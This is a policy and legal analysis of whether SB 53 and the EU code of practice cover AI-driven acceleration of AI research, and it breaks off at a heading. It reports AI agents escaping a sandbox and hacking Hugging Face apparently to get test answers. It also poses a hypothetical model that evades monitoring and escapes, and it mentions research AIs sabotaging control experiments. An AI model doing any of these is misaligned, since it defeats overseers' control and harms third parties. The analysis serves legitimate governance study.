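# Whether legal definitions of catastrophic AI risk cover the automation of AI research

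## Automated AI research and the two legal definitions at issue

The California statute SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both set out how developers of the most advanced AI models should look for large-scale risks in their systems. Each defines the risks it covers, and developers have no duty under those rules to assess, mitigate or report a danger that falls outside the definition. It is unclear how far either definition covers the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of building the next AI systems. This automation can make AI progress much faster without injuring anyone or destroying anything, so it fits awkwardly into rules about catastrophes.

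### What automated AI research is

Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research and development (writing code, designing and running experiments, training models) with little or no human labour. Ordinary coding assistance covers much less of this work. A researcher using a coding assistant decides which idea to test and how, asks for a function or a bug fix, reads the code and runs the experiment herself. An automated researcher would take a one-line description of an idea and produce a finished result, and under full automation it would also come up with the idea.

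The research organisation Epoch AI has a scale for the steps in between, running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an AL5 system as one that would find a problem, work out what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution.

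A company can automate much of its coding while automating little of the rest of its AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) cites a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that AI generated about 90% of internal code. By a measure that Anthropic published later, its Claude models led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026. The two figures measure different things and the first is a round number, but these caveats don't easily explain such a large gap.

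Acceleration, as distinct from automation, is a rise in the pace of AI progress caused by using AI systems in AI research, whether they assist the researchers or replace them. A company can therefore have a lot of acceleration with very little automation. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized an Anthropic risk report on roughly this point, saying the company's argument had overlooked the possibility that research might speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

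Acceleration is also much smaller than the productivity gains that staff report. Anthropic employees who answered informal polls in October 2026 put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. Someone who writes code faster may still have to wait for experiments to run. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had estimated, with low confidence, that the fourfold gain in its title would amount to an effective labour speed-up of about 1.55 times. Anthropic's safety policy, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), counts the pace of progress as doubled when one year brings what would have taken two at the baseline rate, and distinguishes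 this from doubling researchers' productivity. This report uses "doubling" in the policy's sense from here on.

### Whom the two sets of rules bind

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text, which requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment for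 models it uses internally, by default every three months. All of these duties use the defined term, so changing the definition would change the content of the framework, the release report and the summaries sent to the state.

The European code sets out how companies can comply with a statute, the EU AI Act. The Act binds providers of general-purpose models and places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", for now models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, three weeks before those duties began to apply. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, according to an explanation published that month by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI,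 Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support, while Meta announced that it would not sign. A signatory identifies a model's systemic risks, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and compares the result with limits it set beforehand. If a risk exceeds its limit, the company is supposed to mitigate it before releasing the model. Only identified systemic risks go through this process, so something that is not a systemic risk never gets an estimate or a limit of its own.

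Research models raise a further difficulty because a company may never release them. SB 53 expressly requires a company's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The EU AI Act is less clear. Kwon and Casper read its provisions as suggesting that a system used internally is within scope when a company puts it into service for its own purposes, but they also point to an exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research. How far that exemption covers an AI system that does research in-house is a question about the Act's scope, separate from the definition of systemic risk.

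### Harm, event and capability

Suppose someone uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. The deaths are the harm, and the attack is the event that caused them. The model's skill at finding software flaws is a capability, which it had before the attack. A legislature can write a rule about any of these, and the choice determines how early the rule applies. A rule that names only the harm can't be enforced until people have died. A rule about the capability applies as soon as a test detects the skill, but it also covers many models that would never have hurt anyone.

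A risk is a chance of some harm, so a definition of risk has to specify the harm and may also specify the kind of event that must cause it. A capability is a reason to think that the chance is real. SB 53 distinguishes capabilities from risks in the duties it imposes. It requires large developers to set thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", wording that would make little sense if the capability were itself the risk. The European code has a similar structure. According to CSET, providers examine sources of risk, including what a model can do and how much human oversight it has, and then write scenarios showing how each risk could come about.

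Acceleration belongs with the capabilities, but it is further from the harm than most of them. Skill at hacking leads to an attack once somebody uses it. Skill at AI research first leads to a better model, sooner. That model may turn out to be good at hacking, and somebody then has to use it for that. It may also be good at defence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a blog post on how to track the trend, says that dangerous capabilities and benefits might both arrive sooner, and that nobody yet knows whether safety research and defensive tools would keep pace. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the speed of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

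Automated research could also lead to harm through a loss of oversight. The same blog post raises the possibility that AI systems doing research might sabotage experiments meant to keep AI under control. But sabotage is misbehaviour by a particular model, and a law could name it without mentioning acceleration.

### The no-harm case

The rest of the discussion uses one example, called the no-harm case. A developer trains a model that only its own staff can use, and the model helps them do research twice as fast. People choose the research directions, approve the training runs and can switch the model off. Nobody dies or loses property, and the model stays under human control. The model is large enough and the developer rich enough for both sets of rules to apply, and Europe's research exemption is assumed not to apply.

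The example is artificially simple because if it included a stolen model or a falsified experiment, a lawyer could point to that as the risk, and whether the acceleration itself counts as one would remain undecided. Without those complications, the developer has a model after twelve months that it would otherwise have had after twenty-four. Everyone who has to prepare for such a model, inside the company or outside it, has had half the time. The question is whether the developer has anything to assess, mitigate or report.

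### How close current practice comes

By late 2026, at least one company was describing something close to this example. On 17 September, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above. That leaves roughly two thirds at the "collaborates" level, where people still direct the AI closely, and Anthropic did not report full autonomy in any area it measured. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risks.

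Kwon and Casper record that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named as internal goals "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI published an update on its pursuit of automated research in early September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company has described itself as "making strong progress" towards the 2028 goal, a description that cannot be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

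Both companies were reporting on themselves, and public benchmarks do little to verify their claims. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports those scores, acknowledges that such tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies, which CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says is available almost entirely through patchy, voluntary releases.

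The best outside evidence so far came from METR on 5 November 2026, after it had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express reported that scores on the company's own index of benchmark results had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes a little over six months. METR estimated that overall progress was about twice as fast as before, though it said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

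METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty, according to Infobae. In the no-harm case, by contrast, AI causes the whole doubling. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for four fifths of the change, then AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides the credit. The benchmarks might also overstate the models' abilities, since they test tasks that are easy to verify. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

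Five days later, Anthropic went further than METR had. In an amended share prospectus of 10 November, quoted by Zinner, the company determined that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-driven doubling. This is again a company's judgement about itself, and it is partly a forecast, based on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on what it has observed from current models. A report on its newest released model, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had met the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

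Anthropic in late 2026 therefore resembles the developer in the no-harm case fairly closely in pace, but less closely in human direction. METR learned from the staff that research was advancing mainly with AI as an assistant, and saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In August, around 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Its monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human. These review figures cover only safety monitoring, and the researchers who set the agents' tasks presumably look at far more, but "humans direct everything" is already a generous description of this arrangement.

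The industry did cause some harm in 2026. Ghaffary noted that OpenAI had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The no-harm case excludes such intrusions because a law can name hacking directly, regardless of how fast research moves.

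## The reading that SB 53 leaves acceleration out

SB 53 directly names hacking and a few other things a model might do, but not speeding up AI research. On the most natural reading of the statute, the developer in the no-harm case therefore has no catastrophic risk to assess, and so nothing to mitigate or report, however fast its research goes. This reading is hard to reject, but some of the arguments for it are much better than others, and one obvious argument, that the case has no victims, is mistaken.

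The definition is in section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". It is the risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to either of two harms. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following":

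- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute then subtracts three kinds of risk, which matter less and come up below.

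### The no-harm case under each element

The developer can foresee the acceleration, since it measures it. But the adjectives "foreseeable" and "material", neither of which SB 53 defines, describe a risk of death, injury or property loss, and a forecast of faster research is not yet a forecast of any of those. The no-harm case lacks an account of how the faster research would lead to a harm of the required size by the required route. It does not fail merely because it has no victims, since a risk exists before the harm does. A developer whose model could guide someone through making a nerve agent may have a catastrophic risk even if no one ever asks the model for that help.

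SB 53's list of activities covers this developer. The developer never "deploys" the model, which in SB 53 means making it available to a third party, but it does develop and use the model, and either is enough. The causal standard is also broad. A material contribution need not be the only cause or even the main one. If an internal model did most of the work of building its successor, the developer would struggle to argue that the model contributed nothing to what the successor later did. (The argument from a later disaster starts from this point.) But acceleration by itself doesn't injure 51 people, and it doesn't destroy a billion dollars' worth of property unless the argument about intangible property in the next part succeeds.

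The incident requirement is harder to apply because the statute does not define "incident". In ordinary use, an incident happens at a particular time, like an explosion or a power cut. A research programme that runs at double speed for a year doesn't fit that description. A lawyer could argue that one moment within the year, such as the completion of a training run, was the incident. That reading is strained, but the word alone probably doesn't rule it out.

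The requirement can also be read as applying only to property damage. The words "arising from a single incident" come directly after "property", with no comma, and lawyers have a rule of thumb that a trailing phrase modifies only the nearest thing before it. On that reading, the incident and the three kinds of conduct would limit only the property branch, and a risk of more than 50 deaths would count however the deaths came about. That would greatly broaden a definition the drafters otherwise kept narrow, and they don't seem to have intended it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists both harms and then adds: "Such harm must arise from a single incident". Even if the grammatical reading were correct, it wouldn't bring acceleration that kills nobody within the definition.

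The listed conduct is the most serious obstacle. The research model writes code, runs experiments and trains other models, and none of this is help with a weapon. Under the second item, a model must both act without meaningful human oversight and commit a cyberattack or one of four crimes. People supervise the research in the no-harm case, so it does not meet the first condition. Even a company at AL5 on Epoch AI's scale, with no human in the loop anywhere, would not meet the second, because AI research is neither a cyberattack nor one of those crimes. SB 53 does not treat missing human oversight as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

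The third item, evading control, requires an act by the model, so thin human supervision is not enough to meet it. Supervision can become thin when tens of thousands of agents are working at once, as they were at Anthropic. But a developer who stops checking its agents' work has given up some control voluntarily, and its model has not evaded anything in the ordinary meaning of the verb. If the model used the lack of checking to escape its restrictions, that would be evasion, but it would no longer be the no-harm case.

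The list is also closed. The drafters wrote "any of the following" and then three items, without "including" before them or "similar conduct" after them. A court would therefore have no wording to support adding research acceleration as a fourth item.

None of the exclusions changes the result, since an exclusion can only take things out of a definition. If acceleration did somehow get in, they would do little to remove it:

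- SB 53 excludes risks from information that a model outputs when much the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A system that merely recombined published techniques might benefit from this. One that discovered new techniques would not.
- It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which is no use to a private company doing research for itself.
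- It excludes harm that a frontier model and other software cause together, unless the model's own contribution was material. Research models always work in combination with other software, but in the no-harm case the model is responsible for the entire doubling, so it would be odd to call its contribution immaterial.

### Whether lost business is lost property

The best attempt to find a harm in the no-harm case relies on financial losses. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", and intangible property can include patents, licences, trade secrets and rights under a contract. A rival might spend $2 billion on training a model and licensing data for it, only for the developer's next model to make the whole investment obsolete a year early. Workers whose jobs the next model can do might lose their wages. Across an industry, these losses could easily exceed $1 billion.

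Part of this argument is stronger than it looks, because section 22757.16 provides that "loss of value of equity" does not count as damage to or loss of property. Legislatures don't usually exclude something that was never covered, so the provision suggests that a fall in the value of an intangible asset might otherwise have counted. A fall in the value of the rival's shares is excluded, but the rival itself could still point to the value of its model or its licences. The September analysis doesn't settle whether this inference is sound. The Assembly committee wrote in one place that the amendment "clarifies" the treatment of equity, which would make it only a precaution. Elsewhere it listed the amendment among the bill's new exemptions, which would mean that equity losses would otherwise have counted.

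Workers have a weaker claim. Someone who loses an ordinary job loses income she expected to earn, and courts don't usually treat that expectation as property. Until July 2025 the bill referred to damage to "rights in money or property", but amendments its author accepted that month changed this to damage to, or loss of, property. Even the earlier wording would probably not have covered her lost future wages, though it would have covered wages she was already owed.

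Even if a court accepted that the rival's stranded investment is lost property worth more than $1 billion, the loss would still have to arise from a single incident. Losing customers over several quarters doesn't look like one, though the rival could point to the day the developer released the stronger model that its research had produced. Even then, the incident must involve a frontier model doing something on the definition's list. Theft is on the list, but making a competitor's product obsolete is not theft or anything else listed. If the research model had broken into the rival's servers and copied its trade secrets without supervision, the definition could well apply, but it would apply in the same way if the company's research were proceeding at the normal pace.

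The committee's staff knew about economic harms of this type. The background section of the September analysis lists labour market disruption and market concentration among the "systemic risks" of AI, a category taken from the International AI Safety Report. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions neither, which makes it harder to argue that the drafters meant to cover them with the word "intangible".

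### Evidence elsewhere in the statute

In finding (j) at the start of the act, the Legislature expresses concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives as examples AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The absence of AI research from these examples is only weak evidence that the act leaves acceleration out, because the word "including" introduces them and so allows for similar risks that aren't listed. The phrase "malicious uses and malfunctions" is stronger evidence, because in the no-harm case nobody is misusing the model and it is working as its developer intended.

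SB 53 has a separate list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. It has four entries:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
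- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A rise in the pace of research does not fit any of the events that SB 53 requires a company to report. One of those events, deception by a model, requires no injury, so the Legislature was evidently willing to require reports before any harm has happened. But deception is the only such event on the list, and the company must still connect it to catastrophic risk, whose definition requires a single incident involving listed conduct.

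The statute's provision for updates does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. Under section 22757.14, California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year and advise the Legislature whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who is bound by the rules. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The September analysis notes that the department could recommend criteria based on what models can do, rather than on computing power or revenue alone. Skill at AI research could therefore, in principle, become one of the tests for whether a model is a frontier model. The developer of such a model would then have to assess the same catastrophic risks as other covered developers, but acceleration still would not be one of them. The department is free to point out this gap, but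 the statute doesn't require it to.

Two provisions of the act give some support to the opposite reading. Section 5 instructs courts to construe the act liberally to give effect to its purposes, and finding (k) describes a need for legislation "to track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and alert policymakers to serious risks. A doubling in the pace of research would be among the most important facts about that frontier. If the definition were vague, these provisions might well decide the question. But liberal construction helps a court choose between possible meanings of a word, and it is difficult to find a meaning of "cyberattack" or "theft" that covers training a better model. The alerts that finding (k) calls for also concern "serious risks and harms", and the operative part of SB 53 defines which risks its duties cover.

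The Legislature wrote the definition a second time in the whistleblower chapter that the act adds to the Labor Code. That version is wider in one respect, because it refers to foundation models without the computing threshold, but it lists the same three kinds of conduct.

### How the definition changed during drafting

At the beginning of March 2025, SB 53 still contained only protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025). The bill then used the term "critical risk". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, gives the same definition for the version of 27 March. By the summer the bill also required developers to publish safety protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a reworked definition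 in its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, which has the same title as its September analysis.

| Version | Harm | How the harm must come about | What the model does, or can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or over $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | "Through" one of four routes | Creation and release of a weapon of mass destruction; a cyberattack; conduct with limited human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence; evading control |
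| 8 July 2025 | The same | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct involving a "dangerous capability" | Capacity to give expert-level weapons help; to conduct or assist in a cyberattack; to commit extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention; to evade control |
| Enacted, September 2025 | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident | Giving expert-level weapons help; an unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control |

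None of these versions mentions AI research, so acceleration was not removed when "dangerous capabilities" collapsed into "catastrophic risk", as the Assembly committee reported in September. Some changes also broadened the definition. The casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50. Between March and July, the drafters also added "use" to the list of a developer's activities, and replaced a risk that those activities "will result in" harm with a risk that they will materially contribute to it.

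Other changes to the bill did make it harder to argue that SB 53 covers acceleration. The July text included the phrase "course of conduct", which describes a year of fast research much better than "single incident" does. That phrase would have made the argument about timing easy, although the no-harm case would still have failed because the July text also required a dangerous capability. Courts often give some weight to a legislature's decision to remove words it had considered, so the removal of "course of conduct" may count against reading acceleration into the law.

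Dropping "dangerous capability" as a separate term had a larger effect. The July amendments would have required developers, whether or not they found a risk of mass casualties, to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, disclose whether a model had reached one, and assess dangerous capabilities that arose from internal use. If the drafters had added AI research to that version's list of capabilities, the law would have covered the no-harm case. Adding it to the enacted list would not be enough, because a developer could still point out that no single incident was likely to kill 50 people or cost $1 billion.

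The July amendments also contained a fifth kind of critical safety incident: reaching, for the first time, a threshold for a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk that the developer had set in its own protocol. This was the closest SB 53 came to requiring developers to report acceleration. A company like Anthropic, whose policy has a threshold for AI-driven doubling, might have had to tell the Attorney General within 15 days of meeting it. The company could have objected that the bill's own definition of a dangerous capability did not include research, but the committee's summary referred more loosely to "certain capability thresholds designated by the large developer". The enacted statute does not include this fifth kind of incident.

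The drafting history is decent evidence that the Legislature wanted the definition to require a single incident rather than a course of conduct, but it is poorer evidence that anybody decided to leave AI research out. In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explains that the bill had come back because the Assembly amended it substantially on the floor after July. According to the committee, the narrowing was meant to address "opposition concerns". The changes it lists deal with matters such as audits, penalties and the size of company the bill would cover, and none concerns AI research.

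In the September analysis, the committee's staff wrote that a sufficiently advanced AI could take on the task of "creating its own successor", which some people call a technological singularity, before moving on to other subjects. Legislators vote on the text of a bill, not the background section of a staff analysis, so this doesn't prove that they considered the idea. But it does make it harder to excuse the omission by saying that nobody in 2025 could have foreseen automated AI research.

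The July analysis also compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which had passed the state legislature and was awaiting the governor's decision. The committee found that the two bills defined risks and critical incidents "similarly". New York has since amended its act, so this comparison with the mid-2025 bill can't establish what the amended law covers.

### The wider definition in SB 1047

California's Legislature had passed broader language a year earlier in SB 1047, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to guard against "critical harm". The definition in the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), first lists three specific kinds of harm: mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and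 harm on the same scale from crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight. It then adds "Other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that the bill already had a similar catch-all in June 2024, so it survived that summer's amendments.

The catch-all did not include the requirement that makes acceleration hardest to cover under SB 53. A grave harm could have come about by any route, provided that a covered model caused or materially enabled it, and it did not have to arise from a single incident. Acceleration that caused no harm would still have fallen outside the definition, since a faster research programme is not itself a grave harm to public safety. But a lawyer could have argued for coverage if the acceleration had, for example, exposed hospitals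 and power companies to new threats before they could put defences in place. Courts tend to interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by reference to the specific items before it, and these were all very violent or very expensive, so the argument would have been difficult, though not hopeless.

SB 1047 also came closer than any version of SB 53 to mentioning automated AI research. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol explaining how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm. If the tests found no connection between creating another covered model and such a harm, the developer would have had no further duty under the provision. But even in the no-harm case, where a model is helping to build its successors at twice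 the normal speed, the developer would have had to explain in writing how it was testing for danger from that activity.

Newsom does not appear to have vetoed SB 1047 over its catch-all or its provision on models that create models. In the passages of his veto message that the Assembly committee reprinted in 2025, he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting, and was not based on evidence about where AI was heading. Those passages contain no objection to either provision. SB 53 nonetheless has no counterpart to either, so anyone arguing that it covers a model that builds other models has to rely on the words "materially contribute".

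## The reading that SB 53 reaches acceleration through a later disaster

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk arguably covers some acceleration of AI research. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a developer's use of "a frontier model" will materially contribute to harm from an incident involving "a frontier model", and it does not specify that both phrases refer to the same model. A company could use one model to build a second model that causes a disaster. On this reading, using the first model for research can pose a catastrophic risk even if that model never does anything on the definition's list.

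The argument is probably correct, but it makes acceleration only a possible contributing cause of a listed disaster, not a risk by itself. A developer that can see no plausible route from its research to such a disaster therefore still has nothing to assess. Kwon and Casper provide one of the argument's factual premises, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, make a point that counts against it. The two-model argument is an inference from the statute's wording, and no court ruling supports it.

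### Whether the definition allows for two models

The drafters' choice of articles favours reading the main definition as covering two different models. In the text that AGORA reproduces, one exclusion concerns harm that "a frontier model" causes in combination with other software, and it applies depending on whether "the frontier model" materially contributed. The word "the" shows that the drafters meant the same model both times. The main definition instead uses "a frontier model" twice. Other sections also tie models to a particular company by referring to a developer's internal use of "its frontier models". The definition has no such word, so the second model might even belong to a rival that had obtained the first company's training methods.

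This is decent evidence, though a court could reasonably decide that the drafters were just careless in their choice of articles. The duty to set thresholds refers to whether "a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", which seems to describe a single model whose own abilities are dangerous.

In practice, it may also be hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep fine-tuning an internal system without the separate releases that outside customers expect. If a company continually retrains a research model using what the model discovers, whether the model that escapes in December is the January model or its successor depends partly on how the company labels its versions. SB 53 accounts for some of this by including the computing power used to modify "a preceding foundation model" when measuring a model's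 size.

Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of external use, arguing that when a company uses its best systems for research, it determines which products will exist later "and on what timeline". They quote Dario Amodei saying that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". That makes it realistic to suppose that one model contributes to another, but the reading also requires a link between that contribution and a disaster.

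### A worked example

Suppose the developer in the no-harm case then builds a successor. Model A, still under human control, designs most of the training for model B. It selects the data, writes the rules for rewarding good answers and runs the experiments used to choose between methods, while people approve each stage. B is ready a year earlier than it would have been without A. During a test, B gets past its monitoring and reaches servers outside the company. Over one weekend, it ruins equipment and data worth $1.2 billion.

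| Element of the definition | In the example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model | The company uses A and develops B | Met |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | $1.2 billion in ruined equipment and data | Met |
| A single incident | One escape, over one weekend | Met |
| The incident involves a frontier model | B escapes, and A has no part in it | Arguable: depends on the two-model reading and on B's size |
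| Listed conduct | B evades its developer's control | Met |
| Material contribution | A designed most of B's training | Needs evidence of what A's work, or its speed, changed |
| A foreseeable and material risk | The company has to judge this while A is at work and B does not yet exist | Arguable, and needs evidence |

Most of the elements marked "met" describe the disaster, which the company can't observe when it must make its assessment. They show only that the disaster is the kind SB 53 covers. Whether the company had a catastrophic risk while A was at work depends on how likely such an event looked at the time.

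The argument could also fail if B is trained with too little computation to be a frontier model. If A is good at research, it may find methods that let the company train B without exceeding SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. B's escape would then fall outside the definition however much damage it did. This applies only if the company trains B from scratch, because if B is a modified version of A, the computation used to train A counts too.

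It is similarly unclear whether SB 53 covers a model that escapes halfway through its training, because a model that has not yet passed 10^26 operations is arguably not yet a frontier model. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked for an amendment to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. The request may be partly unnecessary, since the definition already covers risks from a model's "development".

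### The Hugging Face breach and evading control

B's escape resembles a July 2026 incident, except in the scale of the damage. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its agents broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment. They evaded their developer's control in any ordinary sense, and they probably also committed a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. So a model can do what the definition lists without causing anything close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

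California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the breach under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That threshold is the definition of a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena examined the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and found every part of it open to argument. They thought the hardest part to satisfy was the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". They called the breach "quite attenuated" from the mass injury or damage that the statute is meant to address.

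KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave a simpler explanation, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which appears only in the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment.

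Snow's answer was about reporting, and it leaves open whether the models posed a catastrophic risk before they escaped. A company can have a catastrophic risk to assess even if it never has an incident to report. Even so, if an actual escape is far from causing mass harm, a model used to improve training methods is even further from it. This is the strongest point against the two-model argument in Arnold and Llerena's analysis, although they were writing about a different provision.

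### Whether anyone can foresee what an unbuilt model will do

After July 2026, a developer can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a frontier model evading control. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. When California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has tested this allegation. The claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports, so the case may never settle what "foreseeable" means in SB 53.

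Bonta's office also had more information than the company in the worked example has. It alleged that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the example, A is still designing B's training, and nobody has tested B yet.

California courts don't usually require a person to foresee the details of an accident. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), a negligence case, the state's Supreme Court said that judges deciding whether someone owed a duty of care should ask whether the general category of conduct was sufficiently likely to lead to the kind of harm that followed. If a court applied that approach to SB 53, the company would have to foresee that research like A's was sufficiently likely to produce a model that escapes and does damage on this scale, but not the details of B's weekend. A general worry that better models are more dangerous would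 not be enough.

The requirement that a risk be "material" is harder to satisfy, because SB 53 sets neither a minimum probability nor a period over which to measure the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new generation of a company's models has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a listed disaster. A company that builds one generation a year runs an annual risk of 0.1%. If it doubles its pace, the annual risk rises to just under 0.2%. But the risk from each model stays the same, so a company that assesses one model at a time could truthfully say that acceleration had added no risk.

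Acceleration raises the risk from each model only if something else gets worse as a result. The company might have less time to test B, or hospitals and banks might have less time to repair the software that B can attack. Both can be checked. For instance, a company can compare how many weeks it spent testing each of its last few models. If that number has halved while the models have become better at hacking, the case for a material risk is much stronger than a doubled pace alone would make it.

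Without evidence of this type, the two-model reading covers too much. Arnold and Llerena observe that skill at autonomous hacking raises the potential consequences of AI agents' actions, but that most other improvements in capability do too. If raising the potential consequences were enough, most improvements to frontier models would count as catastrophic risks, and the word "material" would exclude very little.

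### How remote a cause can be

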